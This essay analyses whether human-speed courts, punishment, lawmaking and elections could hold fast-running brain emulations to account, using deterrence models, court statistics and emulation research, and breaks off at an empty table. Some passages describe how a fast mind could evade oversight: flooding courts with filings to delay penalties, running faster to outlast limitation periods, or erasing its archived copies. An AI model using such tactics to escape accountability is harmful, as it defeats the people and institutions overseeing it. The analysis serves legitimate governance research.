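# Human-Speed Law and Democracy as Constraints on Fast-Running Emulated Minds

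## Emulated minds, running speed and the pace of public institutions

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The software is also called a whole brain emulation or a mind upload, and the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of such minds, calls it an "em".

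People who work on AI safety are interested in emulations because an emulation would start with a human's motives and habits, so nobody would have to design acceptable motives from scratch. But it would also be software, so its operators could copy, store or pause it and, with enough hardware, run it hundreds or thousands of times faster than a living brain. Courts, police forces, regulators and elections hold people to account over months and years, and a mind running 1,000 times faster than its judges would experience about 83 years in one calendar month.

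### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs. An emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist would either have the memory or say that it had none.

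Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, similarly defines an em as a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one particular human brain and has that person's mental habits and style. He assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks, so his ems stay recognisably human in very odd circumstances.

If a copy matched its original only in familiar situations, the original's clean record would be weak evidence of how the copy would behave in unfamiliar ones. Living 1,000 times faster than one's neighbours would be extremely unfamiliar.

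Building an emulation takes three kinds of work. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain to learn how the cells respond. They map the wiring, which at present means chemically preserving a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging each slice. Then they write a computer model that combines the recordings with the wiring map. The mapping destroys the brain, so the first human volunteer would not survive it in the ordinary sense.

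### The state of the work in late 2026

Brain emulation is still far from human scale. According to the web edition of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. Most of the solid results so far come from the roundworm and the fruit fly.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a software replica of a fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses (the junctions between neurons), driving a simulated body that walked and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the replica cannot form a memory because the model contains no rules for changing its connections with experience. On 3 September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male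 fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, made by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). It includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body along the real wiring.

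Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations with code that he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single track of the game and made little use of what it saw. The map itself gives the number of connections between any two neurons, but not the strength or speed of each connection or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them from the literature or fit them. The simplest version, published by Shiu and colleagues in 2024, gave every neuron identical settings and converted connection counts into strengths using one constant found by trial and error.

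Zanichelli and colleagues credit models of this family with successful predictions about the circuits for feeding and grooming. It is doubtful how far that success carries over to mammals. Mineault notes that one fly's brain is wired much like another's and that this wiring largely determines how the brain functions, whereas learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex.

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim at ten cubic millimetres. The main obstacle has been money. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million to image a whole mouse brain and a further $7–21 billion to pay people to proofread the automated tracing.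 Software is now reducing the cost of proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a system that raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. The largest reconstructed piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its approximately 16,000 neurons.

Schons has guessed at a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, with error bars of ten further years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) quotes and broadly accepts this guess. The memo also estimates that, even with very advanced AI, the physical work would take something on the order of a year, since neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and testing on mice and scanning a human brain would each take months more.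 By the memo's estimate, the work might take roughly six months if everything succeeded at the first attempt, but it could easily take more than twelve.

For accountability, the most important gap is learning. A mind that cannot form memories cannot know about a law passed yesterday, and punishment would have no lasting effect on it. Most models so far hold connection strengths fixed. The same memo treats the rules by which connections change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty. It adds that drugs, hormones, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all shift those rules in living people, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might remain coherent yet drift away from its original, much as a person can change under long exposure to a drug. Any argument that starts from the human character of emulations assumes that someone has solved this problem.

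### Why speed would be a matter of hardware and money

Chemistry sets the pace of a living neuron, while the pace of an emulated one depends on how fast the computer calculates its changes. The computer updates the state of every neuron in steps, each commonly covering a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so ten thousand steps make up one second of experience. If the computer completes those steps in one second, the emulation runs at human speed, and if it completes them in a thousandth of a second, the emulation runs 1,000 times faster. The ratio of brain time to real time is the speedup, written *s*.

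Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed up to at least a million times human speed. Suppose an emulation at human speed costs *c* dollars an hour. At speedup *s* it costs *c* × *s* dollars for each hour on the clock, but it does *s* hours of thinking in that time, so each hour of thought still costs *c* and the buyer gets the result sooner. Under this assumption, anyone who loses money by waiting will choose speed. Hanson takes about 1,000 as the typical speedup, with managers and programmers among the fast emulations and retired emulations running slowly because that is very cheap. At 1,000 times human speed, two emulations need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to converse without a noticeable lag.

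Present hardware is far from reaching such speeds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 top-end graphics processors, mainly because the state of all the synapses has to fit in memory, and would cost around $40,000 an hour. All the processors must finish a step and exchange results before any can begin the next, and at *N* times human speed they have 100/*N* microseconds to do so. At five times human speed they have 20 microseconds, of which computing the neurons uses about 11. At ten times they have 10, which is too few even for that computation. At a hundred times they have one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back. The memo therefore puts the ceiling at roughly five times human speed. Extending the calculation to 1,000 times gives a tenth of a microsecond per step, in which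 light travels only 30 metres. The largest simulation to date, a 2024 run of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 processors, ran about 120 times slower than real time.

These two views conflict less than they seem to, because the memo's ceiling applies to general-purpose chips wired together in a data centre, while Hanson imagines a mature industry with highly parallel machines built to run emulations. Still, cost must stop being proportional to speed at some point, and nobody has shown where. Price is another reason for caution. The memo's figures imply a cost of $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of thought, so at a speedup of 1,000, a single emulation would cost $8–40 million per hour of real time, if cost stayed proportional. A speedup of 1,000 is best read as a guess about a cheap and settled technology. Speedups of 10 or 100 require less, though both still exceed the memo's ceiling.

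An operator with a fixed budget could also run more copies instead of faster ones. A thousand copies at human speed do as much work in a year as one copy at 1,000 times human speed, and may be about as hard for a regulator to keep up with. But during a one-year lawsuit, the fast copy lives through a thousand years, while each of the slower copies lives through only one. In that time the fast copy could learn several professions, change its mind about most things, or make plans that no one on the other side has had time to imagine.

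### Inherited motives and outside constraints

The main argument that emulations would be safe is that a copy of a decent person should be decent. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulated human would be at least mostly aligned, meaning that its aims would roughly fit human ones, but warns that such a person would be both very powerful, through fast and self-modified thought, and disconnected from humanity. For example, a bookkeeper keeps honest accounts partly out of conscience and partly because an auditor may check them and fraud can be prosecuted. A brain scan would copy the conscience, but the auditor would still work at human speed, so a bookkeeper running at 1,000 times that speed would live through a thousand years between annual audits. How much ordinary good behaviour depends on outside enforcement is an empirical question and somewhat disputed;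 Hanson, in other writing, has put more weight on shared law than on shared values.

Accountability means being answerable to others who can find out what one did, judge it, penalize it and change the rules. Dividing accountability into five steps is useful because people carry out each step by different means and at a different pace.

1. **Someone makes a rule.** A legislature passes a statute or an agency issues a regulation. For the bookkeeper, this is the law on fraud and the accounting standard.
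2. **Someone notices a breach.** An auditor finds a false entry, a client complains, or a colleague reports it.
3. **Someone judges it.** A court or tribunal decides what happened and whether it broke the rule.
4. **A sanction or a stop follows.** The bookkeeper pays a fine, loses a licence or goes to prison, or a court orders the conduct to end.
5. **Someone changes the rule or the officeholder.** If the law turns out to have a hole in it, legislators mend it, and if they do not, voters can replace them.

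The middle three steps happen in sequence, so speeding up one shortens the total by no more than the time that step takes. Suppose an auditor takes six months to spot the false entry and a court then takes eight months over the case. Software that spotted the entry immediately would cut the total by less than half. At a speedup of 1,000, the bookkeeper would still have 667 subjective years between the act and the verdict. Delay may also weaken the threat of punishment if people care less about more distant penalties. The first and last steps work on a longer cycle and determine whether the rules fit what fast minds are doing.

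### From clock time to subjective time

Clock time is time as ordinary clocks and calendars measure it. Subjective time is time as the emulation lives it. The conversion is

subjective time = *s* × clock time.

At a speedup of 1,000, an emulation gets through an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds and a forty-year career in just under 15 days. A government office that closes at five on Friday and opens at nine on Monday is shut for more than seven subjective years. The formula holds only if the emulation runs at a constant speed without pausing. If its operator pauses it for half of a wait, it experiences half as much time.

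The table applies the formula to some common public procedures. The court figures are national medians for 2025 from the U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. The example of a major statute is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 and which entered into force on 1 August 2024. For US regulation, the table counts only the 30 days that the Administrative Procedure Act ordinarily requires between publishing a rule and putting it into effect, and leaves out the earlier drafting and public comment.

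| Procedure | Clock time | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency rule, minimum wait from publication to effect | 30 days | 10 months | 8.2 years | 82 years |
| US federal civil case, filing to disposition | 7.0 months | 5.8 years | 58 years | 583 years |
| US federal felony case, filing to disposition | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | 69 years | 692 years |
| Any case that takes a year | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
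| US federal civil case that goes to trial, filing to trial | 34.6 months | 29 years | 288 years | 2,883 years |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 33 years | 328 years | 3,280 years |
| Four-year term of office | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |

The civil median may be unreliable. It was 18.2 months in 2024 and fell to 7.0 a year later, while a separate official count, the U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*, gives 15.6 months for the year to September 2025. The most likely reason for such swings is mass litigation, in which thousands of linked claims stay open for years and then close together. The U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* for the year to June 2026 lists 125,478 civil cases more than three years old, 26.2% of all pending civil cases. More than half of them are in two districts, New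 Jersey and Southern Ohio, according to the U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* and its companion tables for the other circuits.

Court times also vary widely by district. A civil case takes a median of 18.8 months to reach trial in the Eastern District of Virginia and 73.3 months in the Eastern District of California. But even the fastest court is slow for an emulated mind running at a high speedup. New Mexico disposes of felony cases in a median of 1.9 months, the shortest time of any federal district, which a mind running at a speedup of 1,000 would experience as 158 years. All these times are measured from the filing of the case, so they exclude the investigation before it. They also exclude any later appeal.

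At only ten times human speed, an emulation would wait about as long for a median civil case to end as a human litigant in Eastern California now waits for a trial. That wait is bad, but people live with it, and courts there still function. At five times human speed, the memo's ceiling, a median felony case would take three and a half subjective years and a four-year term would last twenty. Somewhere between 10 and 100 times human speed, the waits would exceed a working life, and human experience with slow courts offers no close parallel beyond that point.

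The gap is just as wide in conversation. If an official takes ten seconds to answer a question, an emulation at a speedup of 1,000 waits 10,000 subjective seconds, or about 2.8 hours. A one-hour interview takes nearly six weeks of the emulation's subjective time. When the emulation thinks for ten subjective seconds before answering, the official waits a hundredth of a second. The emulation could do other work between questions, or it could slow down for the conversation, since in Hanson's scenario emulations can change speed by changing hardware.

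Neither option helps a supervisor who wants to approve each piece of work before the next begins. If an emulation running at *s* times human speed does *w* seconds of subjective work between approvals, and the human takes *r* seconds of clock time to approve, its effective speedup is *w* / (*w*/*s* + *r*). This stays below *w*/*r* however fast the hardware is. With one minute of subjective work between approvals and a ten-second reply, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed works at only about 6 times human speed overall. To keep roughly three-quarters of its speed with the same reply time, it would have to work a full eight-hour subjective day between approvals.

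## What delay does to courts and punishment

Under most laws, people can act without an official's prior approval and face a penalty afterwards if they broke a rule. This suits a fast mind better than needing a supervisor's approval, because the mind never has to stop and wait. But a fast mind experiences far more time before the penalty arrives than lawmakers had in mind when they chose the penalty.

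### Adding delay to the standard model

In the standard economic model of deterrence, which Becker (1974) set out in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if it promises more than the best other use of the same time and resources. Let *g* be the gain from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the cost of the punishment to the offender, converted into money. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, the threat works if

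*p* × *f* > *g*.

Becker discounts the later years of a prison sentence, but his formula has no term for the wait before the sentence begins. Suppose the penalty arrives after *D* clock years, and the offender gives less weight to later events at a discount rate of *r* per subjective year. A mind with speedup *s* lives through *s* × *D* years before the penalty, so the condition becomes

*p* × *f* × e^(−*r s D*) > *g*.

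The table gives the last factor, which is the weight left on a penalty one clock year away.

| Discount rate per subjective year | *s* = 1 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.3% | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.03% | 0.9997 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The top row uses 3%, a rate economists commonly use. At ten times human speed, the threat of punishment loses about a quarter of its deterrent effect, which somewhat better detection or a somewhat larger fine would offset. At 100 times, even if conviction were certain, the penalty would have to be twenty times the gain from the offense to deter it. At 1,000 times, it would have to be about ten trillion times the gain.

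Lawmakers might hope to make up for delay with severity. Becker shows that they can make up for a low chance of conviction in this way: if offenders are indifferent to risk, halving *p* and doubling *f* leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on police. But this does not work for delay when the punishment consists of time. Suppose confinement costs the offender *u* per subjective year and lasts *T* subjective years. Seen from the moment of the offence, its weight is

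*u* × e^(−*r s D*) × (1 − e^(−*r T*)) / *r*.

The term in brackets never exceeds 1, so even an endless sentence weighs at most *u* × e^(−*r s D*) / *r*. At a discount rate of 3%, an endless sentence that began immediately would weigh as much as 33 undiscounted years. If it began after one clock year, it would weigh as much as about 1.7 undiscounted years for a mind at a speedup of 100, and about a tenth of a millisecond for a mind at a speedup of 1,000. A judge could strengthen the threat only by starting the sentence sooner or making each year of it worse.

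Even for people at ordinary speed, lengthening an already long sentence deters little crime and possibly none. Nagin reaches this conclusion in *Deterrence*, where he reviews the five studies he found most convincing. One found that arrest rates were about 20% lower among Californians who had two convictions for serious felonies, and so faced 25 years or more for a third, than among similar offenders who had only one. Studies of longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, and of the harsher penalties that begin at the age of majority found no convincing effect.

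### Fines, patience and prison

The calculation for *s* = 1,000 looks decisive, but it depends heavily on assumptions that may be wrong for emulations.

Fines can remain effective despite the delay because money earns interest in clock time. If an emulation will owe $100,000 in a year and savings pay 5%, it must set aside about $95,000 today, whatever its speed. If it can save and borrow freely, it should value the fine at that amount. In the economy that Hanson describes, which doubles every few weeks, a fixed sum due in a year would be trivial, but a court could add market interest from the date of the offence to restore the full cost.

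This requires the offender to have assets that it cannot spend or hide before judgment. Hanson expects competition to push wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation, which would leave little to seize. A court or regulator could demand a deposit in advance. That would protect victims, but a mind that could not borrow against its deposit would discount the refund as steeply as it would a fine.

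The discount rate is even more uncertain. Only the product of *r* and *s* matters, so a mind that is ten times as patient can run ten times as fast and give the threat the same weight, as the diagonals of the table show. Part of human impatience probably comes from the chance of dying before the future arrives, and that chance might be small for software. Hanson also expects most working emulations to be subjectively old, and thus more conscientious and less inclined to crime than the young. The formula also assumes exponential discounting, but psychologists often fit human choices with a hyperbola, in which the weight is 1/(1 + *r s D*). With the same 3% and a thousand subjective years, the hyperbola gives 0.03, which is still small but hundreds of billions of times larger than the exponential figure.

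Other factors, however, make a delayed penalty less of a deterrent. Hanson thinks that minds grow inflexible with experience and have to retire within a few subjective centuries, so a penalty due in a thousand subjective years would fall on a mind that had retired long before. Its owner might also have erased it or moved it out of the court's reach. If a mind has a 1% chance each subjective year of ending up beyond punishment, a penalty a thousand subjective years away has about one chance in 23,000 of being carried out, so even a perfectly patient mind could ignore it.

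A patient mind that expects to still be running when its sentence begins may face too severe a punishment. At a speedup of 1,000, one clock year of confinement lasts a thousand subjective years. If the mind discounts the future at 0.03% per subjective year, that sentence, starting after a one-year trial, would weigh as much as 640 undiscounted years. At 3% it would weigh next to nothing. If legislators kept today's sentences and counted them by the clock, the threat to fast minds would therefore be either negligible or monstrous, depending on the minds' discount rate, which nobody has measured. Legislators could instead count sentences in subjective time, but then a five-year term would be over in less than two days. Or they could have the prisoner run at human speed, which would make the two counts agree.

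### Evidence on swift punishment

Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that punishment is more useful the sooner it follows the crime, and most specialists still think speed matters. In Dušek and Traxler's survey of scholars who publish on crime (*Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, 2024), 48% said swiftness plays a major role in deterrence. But 35% knew of no evidence about it, and another 22% called the evidence scarce.

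The theory is less clear than Beccaria's remark suggests. Nagin points out that it is always better to postpone a fine, but that someone facing a prison term may reasonably want to get it over with. Respondents to the survey in *Dreading delayed punishment* (2022) strongly and consistently preferred to take a sanction immediately, though less clearly when it was financial. If waiting is unpleasant in itself, delay adds to the punishment. Suppose a mind suffers an amount of dread *d* in each subjective year that a charge hangs over it. Discounted at 3% per subjective year, a thousand years of dread adds up to about 33 × *d*, because the dread starts at once, while the sentence at the end is discounted to almost nothing. No one knows whether a mind would go on dreading something for centuries or get used to it after a decade.

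*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2018) tested delay in a laboratory. Its 296 subjects guessed cards for money and could sometimes cheat by looking. Cheating carried a 25% chance of a fine and a short suspension, imposed immediately, after two more rounds or after four. Subjects cheated most with the two-round delay and less with either immediate punishment or the four-round delay, in which they also had to wait to learn whether they had been caught. This fits dread better than discounting, although the longest wait was only four rounds of a card game.

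In *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, Nagin and Pogarsky (2001) surveyed 252 University of Arizona students about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of punishment predicted offending, certainty much more robustly, but swiftness did not. Severity also mattered less to students who lived more for the present, as a discounting model would predict. A later review by Pratt and Turanovic (2018), *Celerity and Deterrence*, described swiftness as a neglected part of deterrence. Buckenmaier and colleagues cite it for the mixed findings of earlier fieldwork. According to Dušek and Traxler, the review also doubted the practical value of the old psychology experiments behind the belief in swiftness, because they typically measured delay in seconds.

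The best-known field test is HOPE, a probation programme that a Hawaii judge started in 2004. According to Hawken and Kleiman's *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009), a judge warned each probationer that every violation would have consequences. Officers then tested probationers for drugs at random about six times a month, compared with one scheduled test under ordinary probation. Most violations led to a hearing within 72 hours and typically to a few days in jail. In a one-year randomized trial described in Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE*, 13% of HOPE probationers' drug tests were positive, against 46% in the control group. The rate of new arrests was 21% against 47%, and courts revoked probation for 7% against 15%.

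Researchers then randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE (743) or probation as usual (761). The large effects did not reappear. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports rearrest rates of 40% for HOPE and 44% for ordinary probation. Revocation rates were 25% and 22% respectively, and reconviction rates were 28% and 26%. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, rates the programme "Ineffective". *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports that a separate randomized trial in Delaware had similar results.

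Neither the Hawaii success nor the later failure isolates the effect of speed. Dušek and Traxler note that HOPE changed the certainty and severity of punishment along with its timing, and CrimeSolutions adds that not all four later sites held swift hearings. Researchers commonly treat the three factors separately. Cambridge Blog's *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025) criticises this because the factors interact. The discounting model multiplies them, so a change in one alters the effect of the other two.

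Dušek and Traxler came closer to isolating the effect of delay. They studied tickets from automatic speed cameras in a town near Prague, where paperwork had delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later they had the ticketing office's software randomly assign tickets to go out either within four days or after two to four weeks. Getting a ticket reduced a driver's likelihood of speeding by 34 to 44%, and this effect lasted and was about the same size whether the ticket came quickly or late. But drivers were 7 to 9% less likely to pay on time when the ticket took four weeks or more. The researchers think that a late ticket made enforcement look weak.

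Some studies suggest that speed deters crime. Zettler, Morris and colleagues, in *Assessing the celerity of arrest on 3-year recidivism patterns*, matched similar defendants and found results consistent with deterrence theory when arrest came sooner after the offence. *Classical deterrence theory revisited* compared 41 police areas in England and Wales and found that the swiftness of sanctions had a significant effect on theft. Overall, though, the human evidence for a strong effect of swiftness is weak, and considerably weaker than the evidence for certainty of punishment.

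These findings give little reassurance that slow courts could govern fast minds. At a 3% discount rate, a three-month delay reduces the weight of a penalty by only 0.7%, so an experiment like the Czech one would detect no effect even if the model were right. The same model predicts that a penalty delayed by a thousand years would carry almost no weight. Three subjective months pass in nine clock days at a speedup of 10, in 22 hours at 100 and in a little over two hours at 1,000. A legal system that caught and punished offenders within those times would be inside the range tested in the Czech experiment. For longer delays there is only theory, and its predictions depend on the discount rate.

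### Stopping harm and paying for it

Courts deter people and also order them to stop, and an earlier order can stop them sooner even if swiftness has no psychological effect. Dušek and Traxler call this the mechanical benefit of a quick ticket. Drivers slow down once the ticket arrives, so an earlier ticket means more days of slower driving.

If an emulation with a speedup of *s* does *h* of harm in each subjective day and a judge needs *t* clock days to issue an injunction (an order to stop), the emulation does *h* × *s* × *t* of harm before the order. For example, an emulated bookkeeper with a speedup of 1,000 might divert $100 in each subjective day. An emergency order within one clock hour would limit the loss to about $4,200. If the order took a clock day, the loss would be $100,000, and if the theft continued until a judgment after seven months, the median for a US federal civil case,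 the loss would be about $21 million. A human bookkeeper stealing $100 a day would take about $21,000 in those seven months.

This calculation assumes that harm grows as fast as the mind thinks, which is often untrue. If the stolen money comes from human customers, the bookkeeper can take it only as fast as they pay. A mind that wants to poison a river has to wait for trucks to deliver the poison. The calculation applies best where the victims or the systems under attack are also software, as in financial markets. In the 2010 Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for any judge to have held a hearing.

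Emergency orders also depend on knowing what to forbid, and where the law is unsettled, the parties argue about that first. Lawfare cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies, many of them stalled, some in early disputes over which court has jurisdiction. A fast-running defendant could abandon the disputed practice, and perhaps several that replaced it, before the courts decided which of them should hear the case.

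Delay weakens compensation less than it weakens other remedies. A human victim waits one year for a one-year case no matter how fast the wrongdoer thinks, and interest can cover the cost of the wait. An emulated victim running 1,000 times faster than a human experiences that year as a thousand years, so if it lost its livelihood, the interest comes far too late. Either victim needs a defendant that can pay, and a loss that grows at a thousand times the usual rate will soon exceed what a single mind owns. Compulsory insurance would help, and it would also give insurers a reason to monitor the emulated minds they cover, though their staff would have to work fast enough to keep up.

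### Proof, time limits and identity

Long delays ordinarily spoil evidence. Witnesses forget, and a defendant who had lived 583 subjective years since the event might remember nothing of it. But Hanson suggests in *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, that courts could use archived copies of an emulated mind from just before a key event to infer what it intended and knew. Such a copy would be a witness whose memory was minutes old, however long the case had taken, and no human court has anything comparable. Investigators could start the copy at human speed and interview it in the ordinary way.

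Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes. At a speedup of 1,000, that means a copy every 0.3 seconds, or about 105 million a clock year, so somebody would have to pay for the storage and decide how long to keep the copies. The defendant should not hold the archive, because it could erase copies of the relevant minutes long before anyone complained. Countries that protect people from having to testify against themselves would have to decide whether that protection covers a saved copy. Hanson expects mind-reading to work only at shallow levels, so investigators would still depend mostly on what the copy told them, which could be a lie.

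Archives would help a court more with intent than with context. To judge whether an act was careless, a court has to know what a sensible person in that position would have done. Hanson thinks the law's "reasonable person" would probably be an emulation. A human who hits back one second after a provocation has acted on impulse, but an emulation running 1,000 times faster has had nearly 17 minutes to calm down. A judge would need to learn such things about a society that had been developing its own customs for centuries since the case began.

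Limitation periods, the deadlines for bringing a case, could be counted in clock time or in the defendant's subjective time, a choice that human law has never had to make. The general limit for US federal crimes is five years. In clock time, that would leave a mind at a speedup of 1,000 open to prosecution for five thousand subjective years. The same limit counted in subjective time would expire in less than two days of clock time, probably before a human victim had noticed the loss. A defendant could also make it expire sooner, and so escape prosecution, by renting faster hardware for a weekend.

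The reasons for time limits on legal claims now conflict over whose time should count. Limits push claimants to act promptly, which favours measuring them in the claimant's subjective time. They also protect defendants from having to answer for a distant past, which favours using the defendant's. The worry about stale evidence mostly disappears if reliable archives exist. The safest rule is probably to use clock time, starting when the victim could reasonably have discovered the wrong, with a duty to preserve the archive until then. This leaves fast minds open to claims for what they experience as an extremely long time, but if their own time counted, the limit would expire before any human could sue.

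That exposure raises the question of whether the defendant at trial would still be the person who was charged. German courts have convicted people in their nineties for work in Nazi camps more than seventy years earlier, so the law already treats someone as the same person across most of a lifetime. A mind at a speedup of 1,000 would experience nearly ten times that span between charge and outcome in a median federal felony case. Hanson is unsure whether identity fades gradually or in jumps as copies of one mind grow apart, and the same doubt applies to a single mind that changes over time.

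How much the delay matters depends on the purpose of the judgment. Compensation requires hardly any psychological continuity, because a debt can stay attached to an account. Locking someone up to protect the public makes sense only if the present mind is dangerous, whatever it did centuries ago. Retribution seems to need a defendant who still has something of the offender's character or memory, and after seven hundred years the defendant may have neither. Deterrence depends on what the offender cares about at the time of the act. An offender that regards its remote future self as a stranger has one more reason to give the penalty less weight.

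Human judges may not be inclined to make such allowances. The Association for Psychological Science describes research by Timothy Kundro of the University of North Carolina in which longer delays were associated with harsher sentences, even when the justice system itself had caused the delays. Judges and other third parties became more severe over time, while victims became more lenient.

### Crowded and flooded courts

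The delay, treated so far as fixed, depends in practice on how many cases arrive, and a fast mind can bring many. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, describe swings in demand as a perpetual challenge for the people who run courts, because court resources are limited.

The simplest model of a queue has cases arriving at random and one judge taking them in turn. If the court can decide 100 cases a month, the average time from filing to decision, in months, is

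1 / (100 − filings per month).

At 90 filings a month, a case takes an average of 0.1 months, or three days. At 99 it takes a month, so a 10% rise in filings makes the wait ten times as long. For a litigant at a speedup of 1,000, the wait rises from about 8 subjective years to 83. At 100 filings a month the average wait grows without limit, and above 100 the backlog grows for as long as the filings continue. Real cases take much longer than the formula gives, since lawyers need time to prepare, but waits rise just as sharply in any queue close to capacity.

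One emulation could supply the extra filings. At a speedup of 1,000, it could spend a subjective week drafting each complaint and still produce about 4,300 a month. The court in the example would need more than three and a half years to decide one month's complaints.

Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, has warned on Forethought's interview podcast of "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators. In computer security, this means using many machines to flood a server with requests so that it cannot answer real users. A fast mind facing prosecution would have a motive to overload a court in a similar way, because delay reduces the weight of a future penalty. At a speedup of 100 and a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, stretching the delay from one calendar year to two cuts that weight from 5% to 0.25% of what it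 would be without delay. Human defendants also try to delay their cases, but they experience a month's delay as only one month.

Today's AI gives some hint of how courts respond when legal drafting becomes cheap. One paper found that people without lawyers brought 11% of US federal filings in 2020 and 17% in 2025, and it attributes the increase to AI. Georgetown Law argues that the data cannot prove this, since the economy also drives such lawsuits and AI-writing detectors are unreliable. In *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*, Harrison Dupré reports the fear that the load will force courts to slow down drastically.

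Cheap legal work can also reduce the number of cases a court can decide. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes litigation as an arms race, in which each side uses any saving to do more work and the other has to match it. Suppose every case in the example then takes 10% longer to judge. Capacity falls from 100 cases a month to about 91. With filings still at 90 a month, the average time rises from three days to more than a month.

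AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw*, however, points out that cheaper drafting lets people write fuller contracts, which leave less to dispute because they settle in advance who is responsible for what. *AI and the law* (2024) predicts that demand for courts will rise on balance in some markets, such as commodity trading and mass consumer goods, but not in others. Two honest emulations with a subjective year to negotiate might foresee nearly everything and never need a judge, but good contracts between others would not make a hostile emulation less dangerous.

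Adding human judges or using faster ones would shorten the queue. Otherwise, courts would have to ration access. They could charge a filing fee, which costs a fast mind as much per case as a slow one, or require persistent abusers to get permission before they sue, as courts in many countries already can. But a high fee also shuts out poor people with good claims, and somebody still has to read the requests for permission.

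## What delay does to lawmaking and elections

Even a court that decided every case within an hour would still apply rules that legislators wrote earlier. Fixing those rules, or voting out the legislators who fail to fix them, usually takes longer than a lawsuit, so a fast mind may be able to exploit a bad law for thousands of subjective years.

### The threat of losing office

Elections restrain officials much as punishment restrains offenders, by threatening a later penalty for misconduct. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, modelled officeholders who can enrich themselves at their constituents' expense. He found that voters control them only partly, and that the degree of control depends on how often elections are held, how much the office pays and how much officeholders could take.

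Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, added that voters see results but not effort. In his model, the incumbent learns how favourable conditions are this term, then decides how hard to work. Voters re-elect any incumbent whose results reach a target. If the target is too high, an incumbent in bad times is sure to lose and may as well pursue private interests, but if it is too low, incumbents can meet it with little effort. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, describes the solution as giving politicians just enough rents (income beyond what they could earn elsewhere) that they do not want to risk losing office.

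Both models can be reduced to one condition. Suppose an abuse is worth *G* to the official today and lowers the chance of re-election by *q*, and re-election is worth *V*. With the next election *t* clock years away and a discount rate of *r* per subjective year, the official does better by behaving if

*q* × *V* × e^(−*r s t*) > *G*.

The table shows how much weight an official gives the next election at the start of a four-year term. The last row shows how close the election must be for the official to give it at least half its full weight.

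| | *s* = 1 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
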